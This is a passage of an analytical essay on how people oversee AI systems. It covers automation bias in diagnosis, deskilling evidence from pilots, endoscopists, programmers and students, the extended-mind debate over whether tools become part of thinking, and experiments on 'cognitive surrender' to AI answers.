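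Language models can give advice in fluent prose, which is harder to dismiss than a coloured patch on an X-ray. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

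The trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of that difference may come from the physicians lacking help on three cases rather than from harm caused by the errors. It also did not compare reasoned advice with a bare answer. It does suggest that 20 hours of training, more than many overseers will receive, did not enable physicians to filter out misleading advice.

### Evidence for and against

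If people tend to accept recommendations that come with explanations, one remedy is to stop giving recommendations. Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes "evaluative AI", in which the person chooses which options to consider and the system offers evidence for and against each. A doctor who suspects a blood clot in the lung would ask the system for evidence for and against that diagnosis, then do the same for pneumonia.

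Diagnostic software that shows how each finding changed its estimate lets a doctor correct a misleading one. Suppose one in five patients with certain symptoms has a clot, which is odds of 1 to 4. The patient has a swollen leg, which is three times as common among people with a clot as among those without, so the odds become 3 to 4. The patient's oxygen reading is normal, which is half as common among people with a clot, so the odds fall to 3 to 8, or a probability of about 27%. (The calculation assumes that the two findings are independent of each other both among people with a clot and among those without.) If the software reported only "clot unlikely", the doctor would have no specific finding to correct. If it shows the evidence, a doctor who remembers that the patient was breathing extra oxygen during the reading can remove that finding. The odds then return to 3 to 4, or about 43%,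 and the patient probably gets a scan.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a system of this kind in *Towards the New XAI*. People who received evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less than people who received a recommendation. They were also slightly more likely to go against the AI when it was right, as one would expect when people do more of the thinking themselves.

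The proposal suits judgement calls particularly well. In Anthropic's trial with 50 analysts, an evaluative agent would have had to make the case for both options, which might have weakened the coin's influence even though neither option was wrong. But Miller's approach takes longer, which matters in an emergency department, and a doctor who never thinks of the right diagnosis will not ask for the evidence on it. The software also still selects which evidence to show. Doctors can't strike out evidence they never see, and it is hard for them to notice that something is missing unless they already understand the disease.

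## Loss of skill

Doctors learn to notice missing evidence largely by diagnosing patients themselves. If software takes over that work, they may lose the ability to check its diagnoses, and their successors may never gain that ability. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in automated industrial plants.

### Bainbridge's argument

Engineers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner.

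Operators also need knowledge of the process to work out what has gone wrong. People find it harder to recall what they seldom use, and in Bainbridge's view they build this knowledge only by acting and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practice leaves them with facts they don't really understand and soon forget.

If a plant needs 1,000 adjustments a year and ten of them are difficult, an operator who makes them all will, on average, have made about a hundred easy adjustments between one difficult one and the next. If a computer takes over the 990 easy adjustments, the operator practises only ten times a year, always on difficult cases.

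Those cases also demand more than ordinary work. Something is already wrong with the process, so the operator has to do unusual things quickly, without having followed what led up to them. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing; an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

The first operators of an automated plant had usually run it by hand, so the plant could rely on skills that later operators would lack. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which need people to intervene least often, may require the most spending on training.

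Bainbridge assembled this argument from studies of operators and did not test it as a whole. The argument is weaker where a failing process can stop. A plant that is cheap to shut down can do so automatically, so nobody has to stabilise it by hand, but an aircraft has to keep flying. A bank whose credit software breaks is more like the plant, since most applicants can wait a day.

### Lost, missing and unneeded skills

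Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes it as relatively easy to detect because the person's current results can be compared with earlier ones. It is also simple to reverse in principle, by resuming practice.

Skill formation fails when someone never acquires an ability. A radiologist who stopped reading scans five years ago has lost some skill, but one who trained with software that always marked the bleed may never have learned to find a bleed without it. The second radiologist has no record of better past performance for comparison. A hospital might discover the problem only after its older staff retire.

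Losing a skill is harmless if nobody needs it to do the work, check the work or take over when the machine fails. For example, few engineers can still use a slide rule, but a calculator does the job better and a second calculator can check the first.

### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked with advanced automation for decades, so studying them can reveal longer-term effects than studying current AI can. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do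 next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

The pilots' knowledge for diagnosing problems was weak, as Bainbridge predicted, but their manual skills had lasted better than she expected. The experiment had no record of how the same pilots had performed years earlier, so some may always have found the mental tasks difficult.

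The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows how hard it is to tell whether pilots lost a skill or never had it. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, flying by hand, let the plane stall and never recovered it, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the crew had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, so they may never have had this skill, although people often cite the accident as an example of deskilling.

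Flying also became much safer over the decades when automation spread. Weaker manual skills can therefore be a drawback of a change that saved lives overall.

### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling through AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software to spot adenomas. The software switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors used it on some days and not on others.

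The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

To attribute the fall to AI, we would need to know what the rate would have been if the centres had never introduced it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling by this comparison: people decide worse without the assistance than they would have done if they had never had it. A before-and-after study measures something else:

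observed change = effect of exposure to AI + change that would have happened anyway.

In Poland, the observed rate fell by 6.0 percentage points. If it would have fallen by 4 points anyway, exposure to AI accounts for only 2. Data from similar centres that did not adopt AI could have been used to estimate the fall without AI, but the study included no such centres.

Other things probably changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more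 than a third of the patients had come for the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

Chance may also have contributed. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if their first quarter had been unusually good by chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this effect, known as regression to the mean, could explain some of the result.

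Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which this kind of software raised detection by about 8 points. If nothing else had changed, the rate on days with AI should have risen well above 28.4%, but it was 25.3%. The Polish figures fit two explanations. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest, earlier trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit because they compared it with doctors whose unaided performance had already suffered from using AI.

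*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published criticism. One objection is that the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall (0.062 before and 0.063 after), which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is not decisive, because advanced adenomas are often large, and a doctor who was losing skill or concentration would probably miss small growths first. Critics also point out that the study did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of their looking. Those times could have shown whether the doctors were hurrying.

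Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They also think it unlikely that the doctors' skills drifted for some unrelated reason, because such experienced people seldom change much in a few months. The same reasoning makes it unlikely that three months of AI on alternate days erased decades of skill. A drop in attention is more plausible, though it is just as bad for a patient whose adenoma is missed.

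### Ten minutes with an AI assistant

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of AI from other changes, because chance decides who gets it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three such experiments, with 1,222 people in total, for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, either alone or with an AI assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The group that had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the other group solved 73% and skipped 11%.

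This gap is overstated because of how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, to remove people who could not do fractions at all, but someone with AI could pass this test by copying answers. Exclusions, including those for inattention, removed 41 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group probably kept more people who were weak at fractions.

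In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the AI appeared, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. The people without AI had a sidebar showing solutions they had already seen, which was removed before the final problems so that both groups lost some help. The gap in final problems solved shrank to 6 percentage points, with the AI group at 71% and the other group at 77%. The AI group included some people who never used the assistant. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a larger gap, 76% against 89%, and the AI group also skipped more questions.

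The second experiment gives the best estimate of the size of the effect on fractions. People solved somewhat fewer problems, and the three experiments give mixed evidence that they gave up sooner.

Liu and colleagues also asked the AI group in the second experiment how they had used the assistant:

| How people used the AI | Share of the group | Unaided problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% |
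| For hints or explanations | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as those who never had AI, but this doesn't show that asking for hints is harmless, because people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Those who ignored the AI (last row) had the same practice as the group without it, yet solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77%. They were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with, even though their scores on the short, easy first test were not significantly different. Part of the gap between people who wanted answers and people who wanted hints may also come from such differences.

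*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found a similar pattern. People who asked a simulated AI for help did worse once it was gone. Their later performance was more closely related to how much reasoning they had done themselves than to how often they had asked for help.

### Learning a programming library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people learn a new skill while AI helps them with a task. In the study, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

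According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while those without it averaged 67%. The group with AI learned less without clearly working faster, as the difference in average completion time was not statistically significant. Some spent up to 11 minutes of the session talking to the assistant. AI did help people finish. Everyone who had it completed both tasks, while 4 of the 26 without it ran out of time on the second.

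The largest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code fails. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for those with AI, and many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works. Programmers had to fix these errors to continue, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned by doing so. This is a problem for oversight, because a person who reviews an AI's code needs debugging more than most other skills.

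Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| Style of use | People | Quiz score | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Kept asking the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
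| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and took about the same time. Those who kept asking the AI to debug their code were the slowest and learned the least. But each style was used by just two to seven people, who had chosen it themselves, so the table is useful mainly for forming hypotheses. For example, the two people who scored 86% may already have been good programmers.

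The experiment gives stronger evidence on its main comparison, though it lasted about an hour. The programmers earned a flat fee, were told to finish as fast as possible, and would probably never need Trio again. An employee who expected to maintain the code for a year would have more reason to study it. But the assistant only answered questions in a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when an agent does the whole job.

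### Students who learned more with AI

AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use AI. All the students then took a test without AI. Those who had studied without it answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and access to AI raised this by 6.7 percentage points. When the students returned a week later for another test and essay without any help, the AI group still scored 5.1 points higher, and its essays were clearer and more relevant to the question.

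Some of the gain on the first test came from cheating. Students with access to AI while studying, whether or not they used it, were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the test's rules, for instance by looking things up. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most about a third of the gain. It is less of a concern for the result a week later, when students who had had access still did better.

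The students spent no less time on the task with AI, but they wrote less and read and searched more. About half of those who used AI had it explain things or otherwise worked with it, while about a third had it do the work. Those who had it do the work wrote much better essays while they had AI, but a week later, without it, this advantage had vanished. Those who worked with it kept more of their gain on the tests, although with so few students the difference between the groups could be due to chance. As in the other experiments, the students chose how to use AI themselves.

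Several differences between the experiments could explain why these students gained when Liu's participants and the programmers lost. The students earned lottery tickets for correct answers, so they had a reason to learn, while Liu's participants got the same pay whatever they solved. The students also could not leave early, so an AI that saved them time on writing gave them more time to read. Outside a laboratory, they might have spent that time on something else, as Contractor and Reyes acknowledge. Finally, the tests covered different abilities. A good explanation can teach someone what gene editing is, but people get better at fractions through practice, which they miss when an assistant does the work.

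Other trials have also found both gains and losses. Contractor and Reyes combined their estimates with 22 others from 13 randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses often occurred when AI could do the learner's practice for them. In one trial, high-school students with an ordinary version of GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam. Gains often occurred when AI was designed to coach the learner.

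Professionals who play the board game Go show that experts can also improve. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, and professionals began studying with similar programs. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a strong Go program to judge 5.8 million moves played by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their moves had changed little for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position.

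This is also a before-and-after comparison, so it has the same basic weakness as the Polish study. But the record covers more than 60 years before the change, which makes a coincidence much less likely than with a three-month baseline. Some of the improvement may come from memorising openings the program often plays. Still, the players made these moves without a computer's help. Because they compete unaided, they have to be able to use what they learn from the program on their own, a pressure that a radiologist whose software is always on doesn't face.

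### Effort or ability?

A person who does worse without AI may have lost an ability, never gained it or stopped trying. We could find out which by offering a reward for good unaided work. The problem was effort if performance recovers at once, and lost skill if it recovers only after weeks of practice. None of the AI experiments described here included this test.

The timing of each study still limits what it can show. People don't forget how to do fractions in ten minutes, so Liu and colleagues must have measured lower effort, missed practice or both. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that neither their results nor Shen and Tamkin's establish a lasting loss of skill.

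The clearest case of lasting skill loss involves older software, an automated accounting system that a group of accountants had used for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their work. Scientific American describes the case, which comes from a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila.

| Evidence | When people worked unaided | What it can show |
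|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Minutes after AI help ended | Lower effort or missed practice |
| Shen and Tamkin | Straight after the task | Failure to learn something new |
| Contractor and Reyes | Straight afterwards and a week later | Learning, and whether it lasts a week |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Within about three months of AI's arrival | Worse results without AI, from skill, effort or other causes |
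| Airline pilots | After years of automated flight | Which abilities are weak, though not whether they were once stronger |
| Accountants | After more than a decade | Lasting loss of routine skills |
| Go players | Over several years of studying with AI | Lasting improvement |

The best-supported finding is that people can fail to learn a skill if AI does the practice for them. There is much weaker evidence that AI makes experts lose skills they already have. That may be partly because powerful AI is new, and a loss that takes ten years to develop could not have shown up yet.

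### Is an unneeded skill a loss?

Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and an executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, used to worry that if something went wrong, younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen and fix it. Tanner (2026) reports in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* that, fifteen or twenty years later, Chehade says surgeons can deal with many of those complications without open surgery. On this view, the younger surgeons were right to spend their training on other things.

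Sometimes a skill is still useful but not worth the cost of keeping the old method. Suppose AI helps doctors find adenomas in 3 more patients out of every 100 when it is on, and habitual use makes them miss adenomas in 6 more out of 100 when it is off. If the AI is off for a share x of examinations, patients gain overall as long as

3(1 − x) > 6x,

which means that x must be less than one third. A clinic whose software fails for a few days a year would be far below that limit. It could accept the whole loss of skill and still find many more adenomas.

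The calculation assumes that everyone knows when the AI is not working. An overseer also has to notice when it is running but gives a wrong answer. Suppose a system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer catches 60% of those errors but wrongly overrides 2% of the correct answers. The reviewer removes 30 errors and adds 19, leaving 39. If, after some years without practice, the reviewer catches only 40% of the errors and wrongly overrides 4% of the correct answers, they remove 20 errors and add 38, leaving 68. The reviewer would have the same authority as before, but the hospital would make fewer errors without the review, since the system alone makes 50.

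A hospital can't treat the ability to read scans as obsolete and also rely on that ability to keep patients safe. A defender of the surgeons' view could answer that the hospital should then stop the review. That may be right if the software has become much more accurate than any doctor. Bainbridge also recognized that a person cannot easily judge the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better than a person. But if the hospital stops the review, it must also stop promising that a doctor checks the result.

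Overseers do not need every skill that the machine has replaced. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering a programming language's exact syntax will matter less as AI writes more code, but that people who supervise the AI will still have to read and debug code and understand the ideas behind it. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, the information scientist Kevin Crowston proposes that society treat a few abilities as "non-negotiable", including verifying a calculation, writing clearly and analysing information. His reason is that people must be able to account for what they do.

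Not everyone needs to keep the skills that matter. Chehade said that surgeons can now handle many, but not all, complications without opening the abdomen, so a hospital still needs someone who can perform open surgery. A few specialists may be enough, as long as some trainees get the practice to replace them.

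## When a tool becomes part of a person's thinking

Losing a skill to a machine may matter less if the machine counts as part of the person. An accountant who can no longer multiply large numbers in their head, but always has a calculator to hand, may not feel that anything is missing. Some philosophers go further and hold that a tool can literally become part of someone's mind, a claim that best fits technology closely integrated with its user. But people are least likely to check the tools they have integrated most fully, which makes oversight harder.

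### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. A player can imagine the shape turning, which takes about a second, or press a button that turns it on the screen, which takes about 300 milliseconds in all. Players use the button to check whether a shape will fit as well as to move it into place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with an implant that turns the image as fast as the button does. Most people would call the implant's work thinking. The button does the same work, and the only obvious difference is that the button is outside the head.

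Under the parity principle, which comes from such cases, a part of the world is part of a person's thinking if it does something we would readily call thinking had it happened in the head.

The principle covers beliefs as well as processes. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed the museum was there even before she recalled it. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed the museum was there before he looked.

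Otto and Inga both use the address without thinking about where it is stored. Many readers object that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, but by the same reasoning Inga believed only that the address was in her memory, and nobody describes her that way.

Not every handy source of information becomes part of a mind. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's notebook:

- he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant;
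- he can get at the information without difficulty;
- he automatically accepts what he reads there;
- he consciously accepted the information in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

They are unsure about the last condition, past acceptance, since people may acquire beliefs without noticing. The conditions can be met to different degrees, so some cases have no definite answer. Clark's later reply to critics, *Memento's Revenge*, leaves out past acceptance and explains that automatic acceptance means the information "should not usually be subject to critical scrutiny".

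### Calculators, maps and chatbots

| Tool | Constantly used | Easily reached | Automatically trusted | Accepted in the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | By some people, for arithmetic | Yes | Yes | No, it works out new answers |
| Navigation app | By some drivers, on every trip | Yes, with a signal | Usually | Saved addresses, but not routes |
| Chatbot | By heavy users | Yes, while the service runs | Depends on the user | No |
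| Chatbot that remembers its user | By heavy users | Yes, while the service runs | Probably, about the user's own past | What the user told it, but not what it inferred |

The calculator fails the last condition because that condition was meant for stored beliefs, and an accountant who types in 347 × 28 did not already believe the answer. The calculator is more like the Tetris button, and may count as part of the accountant's thinking under the parity principle alone. A navigation app both stores the driver's home address, much as Otto's notebook would, and works out a route the driver has never seen.

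Whether a chatbot counts as part of a person's mind depends mostly on trust. Clark thought that Google on a mobile phone would fail this condition, because people do not accept a search result as they accept a clear memory. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* similarly argues that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended", because nobody should automatically endorse its output. However, the condition concerns what people actually do, and some accept whatever a chatbot tells them, which oddly gives the least careful users the best claim to an extended mind.

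A chatbot that remembers its user is closer to Otto's notebook. If someone tells it about a penicillin allergy in March and asks in June which medicines to avoid, it gives back information they once accepted. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) argues that such a system can become part of its user's cognition if the two adapt to each other, the system does the same job as the mental function it takes over, and the two are causally coupled. The paper challenges sceptics who accept that a mind is defined by what it does to name something the system would still lack. One candidate is authorship, because Otto wrote every line of his notebook, while a chatbot may also save its own guesses about the user's preferences, which the user has never seen or accepted.

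### Coupled to a mind, or part of it?

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which means inferring that a thing is part of a mind because it is closely connected to one. They illustrate the fallacy with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Nerve cells, for example, make muscles contract but are not part of the muscle.

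In their view, whether something counts as thinking depends on the kind of process inside it. They propose that thinking must involve content that does not depend on convention. The ink in Otto's notebook means "53rd Street" only because English speakers have agreed on how to write it, whereas a thought about a tree needs no such agreement. They also point out that human memory follows regular patterns, such as better recall of the first and last items on a list. They doubt that anyone will find laws that cover people together with their notepads, photo albums and phones.

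Clark replies that people can solve a logic problem by picturing two overlapping circles. The meaning of the overlap is a convention, yet the picture is part of their thinking. Adams and Aizawa answer that convention settles what circles on paper mean, but that a mental image of them may get its meaning differently. Clark's better example is a Martian who stores pictures of printed words in its brain and reads them later. Most people would call that memory, although the words are as conventional as those in Otto's notebook. As for regular patterns, Clark suspects that processes inside the brain differ from one another as much as they differ from a notebook.

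In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not the Adams of the pencil joke) and Maher deny that the argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy. But they also hold that thinking spreads across a person and a tool only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for the meanings it uses. Otto could perhaps meet this condition by crossing out an address when he finds the museum has moved. Someone who repeats a chatbot's answer and blames the chatbot when the answer is wrong would not meet it.

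Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, objects more cautiously that thinking may depend heavily on tools and surroundings without those being part of it, a view called embedded cognition. For example, if you want to speak to a friend who is the only other person in a room, you can look for the thing that moves instead of forming a detailed mental picture of the room. The room makes your task easier, but it is not part of your mind. Similarly, historians cannot understand the German invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. Rupert argues that if embedded cognition explains the same behaviour as extended cognition, we should prefer it because it changes less of what we already believe.

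Clark and Chalmers argued that simplicity favours their view, since mentioning the notebook in every explanation of what Otto does takes "one step too many". This argument works well for Otto, who uses one notebook for everything, but it is less convincing for someone who moves between a chatbot, a search engine and a colleague, because explaining what they do requires saying which one they asked.

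An overseer who has learned to see danger as the software represents it, like the intensive-care doctor, will find the software hard to check whether it is part of the overseer's mind or only a strong influence on it. This distinction matters more for responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rely on the idea of an extended mind when they treat a drone's software as part of the mechanism by which a commander acts. Clark and Chalmers also suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings could be as serious as interfering with the person. If so, a company that changes a chatbot's memory overnight may be doing something worse than altering a product.

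### Automatic trust against scrutiny

The trust condition leads to an argument against combining integration with oversight:

1. A tool is part of a person's thinking only if the person usually accepts its output without scrutiny.
2. A person can oversee a tool only by scrutinising its output.
3. So the more fully a tool is part of a person's thinking, the less that person oversees it.

The break-even test for human review, with its error rate e, catch rate d and rate of wrongful overrides f, shows what is lost. If the reviewer scrutinises only a share s of the answers, the error rate after review is

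e − s × [e·d − (1 − e)·f].

As the tool becomes more integrated, s falls towards zero and the error rate approaches e, the system's own. The reviewer stops correcting the system's errors, but also stops adding new ones. This is an improvement if the reviewer was making an accurate system worse. But the Northwell Health radiologists corrected far more errors than they added, so a hospital would lose a great deal if the software became fully part of their thinking. Integration can therefore make decisions more or less accurate, but either way the institution can no longer describe the reviewer as a check on the system.

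One way round the argument is to scrutinise the tool at another time. Otto can check an address when he writes it down and then trust it for years. Testing a calculator once is nearly as good, because it will keep multiplying the same way. A chatbot produces a new answer each time, so earlier tests can show how often it is wrong but not whether a particular answer is wrong.

Another way is to have someone else do the checking. Courts look for a second witness rather than expecting a witness to check their own memory. If software has become part of how one radiologist sees a scan, a second radiologist can check the combined judgment of the first radiologist and the software. This fails if the second radiologist has learned to read scans with the same software.

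### Noticing when your own mind is wrong

The argument's second step may set too high a standard. People trust their memory and eyesight automatically, yet they notice some failures without examining every memory or glance. A name feels wrong as they say it, or a stick looks bent in water and they know it is straight. Perhaps a person could oversee an integrated tool in the same way, trusting it by default and reacting when something seems off.

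Clark accepts a similar condition in an interview posted on downes.ca. He says outside information counts as part of a mind only if the brain knows what is there and "roughly how reliable to treat it as being". On this view, even automatic trust has to match how reliable the tool has been.

The philosophers Duncan Pritchard and Orestis Palermos develop this reply in their work on extended knowledge, which asks when a person can know something by means of a tool. They start from the view that knowledge is true belief reached through one's own reliable abilities. Keith Lehrer's story of Mr Truetemp shows why reliability alone is not enough. A surgeon secretly fits Truetemp with a device that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, and he accepts them without wondering where they come from. Most philosophers deny that he knows the temperature, because the device, rather than any ability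 of his own, makes his beliefs accurate.

Pritchard's remedy is for the person to make the device part of their own way of forming beliefs, for instance by learning where its readings come from and why they are reliable. Palermos puts more weight on continual interaction between person and tool. Someone who has used a tool in this way need not check it constantly, as long as they would notice and respond if it went wrong. On this account, Truetemp has not integrated his device, since he merely accepts its readings.

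This reply succeeds against the argument as stated, because it separates trusting a tool from being unable to notice its failures. But it makes oversight depend on whether the user would notice a failure, and people can easily be wrong about that. New Scientist describes a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo in Canada, in which volunteers memorised a list of words and could type it out as an aid. When the researchers slipped an extra word into the saved list, the volunteers were highly confident it had been there all along. Their trust in the list was just like Otto's, and it left them open to tampering.

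Memory and eyesight also have advantages that many tools lack. People often feel doubt when their memory fails, but a chatbot's wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. They have also had a lifetime to learn where their memory is unreliable. A driver quickly discovers a navigation app's mistake by arriving at a closed road, but a clerk who relies on a credit score may never learn which refusals were mistakes.

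### Thinking with generative AI

Clark has since extended the theory to generative AI. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Clark argued in a 2025 article that AI systems can in principle become part of an extended mind, but that people then need "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits that help ensure that thinking done outside the head improves the thinking inside it. The Go professionals who learned from superhuman programs are a good example of this.

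Hygiene restores some of the scrutiny that the trust condition removed, though not necessarily for every answer. A person might decide beforehand which tasks to hand over. *Doom Researching* contrasts a researcher who has AI fetch a reference or convert a unit, but makes the judgements themselves, with one who lets AI decide which questions matter.

José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold go further with their idea of "AI extenders", which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers to the original theory. An extender can improve a person's thinking without the person automatically endorsing what it produces, so the definition allows for oversight. The drawback is that an extender need not be part of the mind in the way Otto's notebook is. It also carries risks that a notebook does not, including manipulation through the tool.

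Psychologists often distinguish System 1 thinking, which is fast and intuitive, from System 2, which is slow and deliberate. *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking* (Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues, 2024) adds a "System 0", a layer of AI tools that process information before it reaches either. The paper describes this layer as shaping the inputs to thinking "rather than simply extending" it, but a later paper, *System 0* (Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues, 2025), calls it a cognitive extension.

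The distinction matters because people can only scrutinise what they are shown. Otto can doubt an address once he has read it. A recruiter who receives a ranked shortlist can question the ranking, but can't assess an applicant whose file never appeared. System 0 could therefore weaken oversight even when a person carefully examines everything they see.

Whether this counts as a new mental system is a separate question. In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Expand the Human Mind*, the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger asks whether people who don't use ChatGPT are fundamentally different from those who do, and notes that critics have predicted the loss of critical thinking at every technical advance. Newspaper editors and librarians also choose what reaches their readers. Whatever it is called, the recruiter's problem depends on whether anyone can look at the rejected files.

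### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call AI "System 3", alongside the fast, intuitive System 1 and the slow, deliberate System 2. They focus on cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treating it as one's own judgement. They contrast it with offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task, for example to a calculator, but keeps reasoning about the whole. Surrender overlaps with deference, but people who surrender may also stop noticing that the answer came from somewhere else.

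They tested this with seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. For each puzzle, they randomly set the assistant to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, both with a short explanation.

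People consulted the assistant on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. In a third experiment, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The table shows the share of all puzzles that people solved, whether or not they consulted the assistant.

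| Group | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They did worse with and without AI, and those who used the assistant at least twice solved 71.3% of puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

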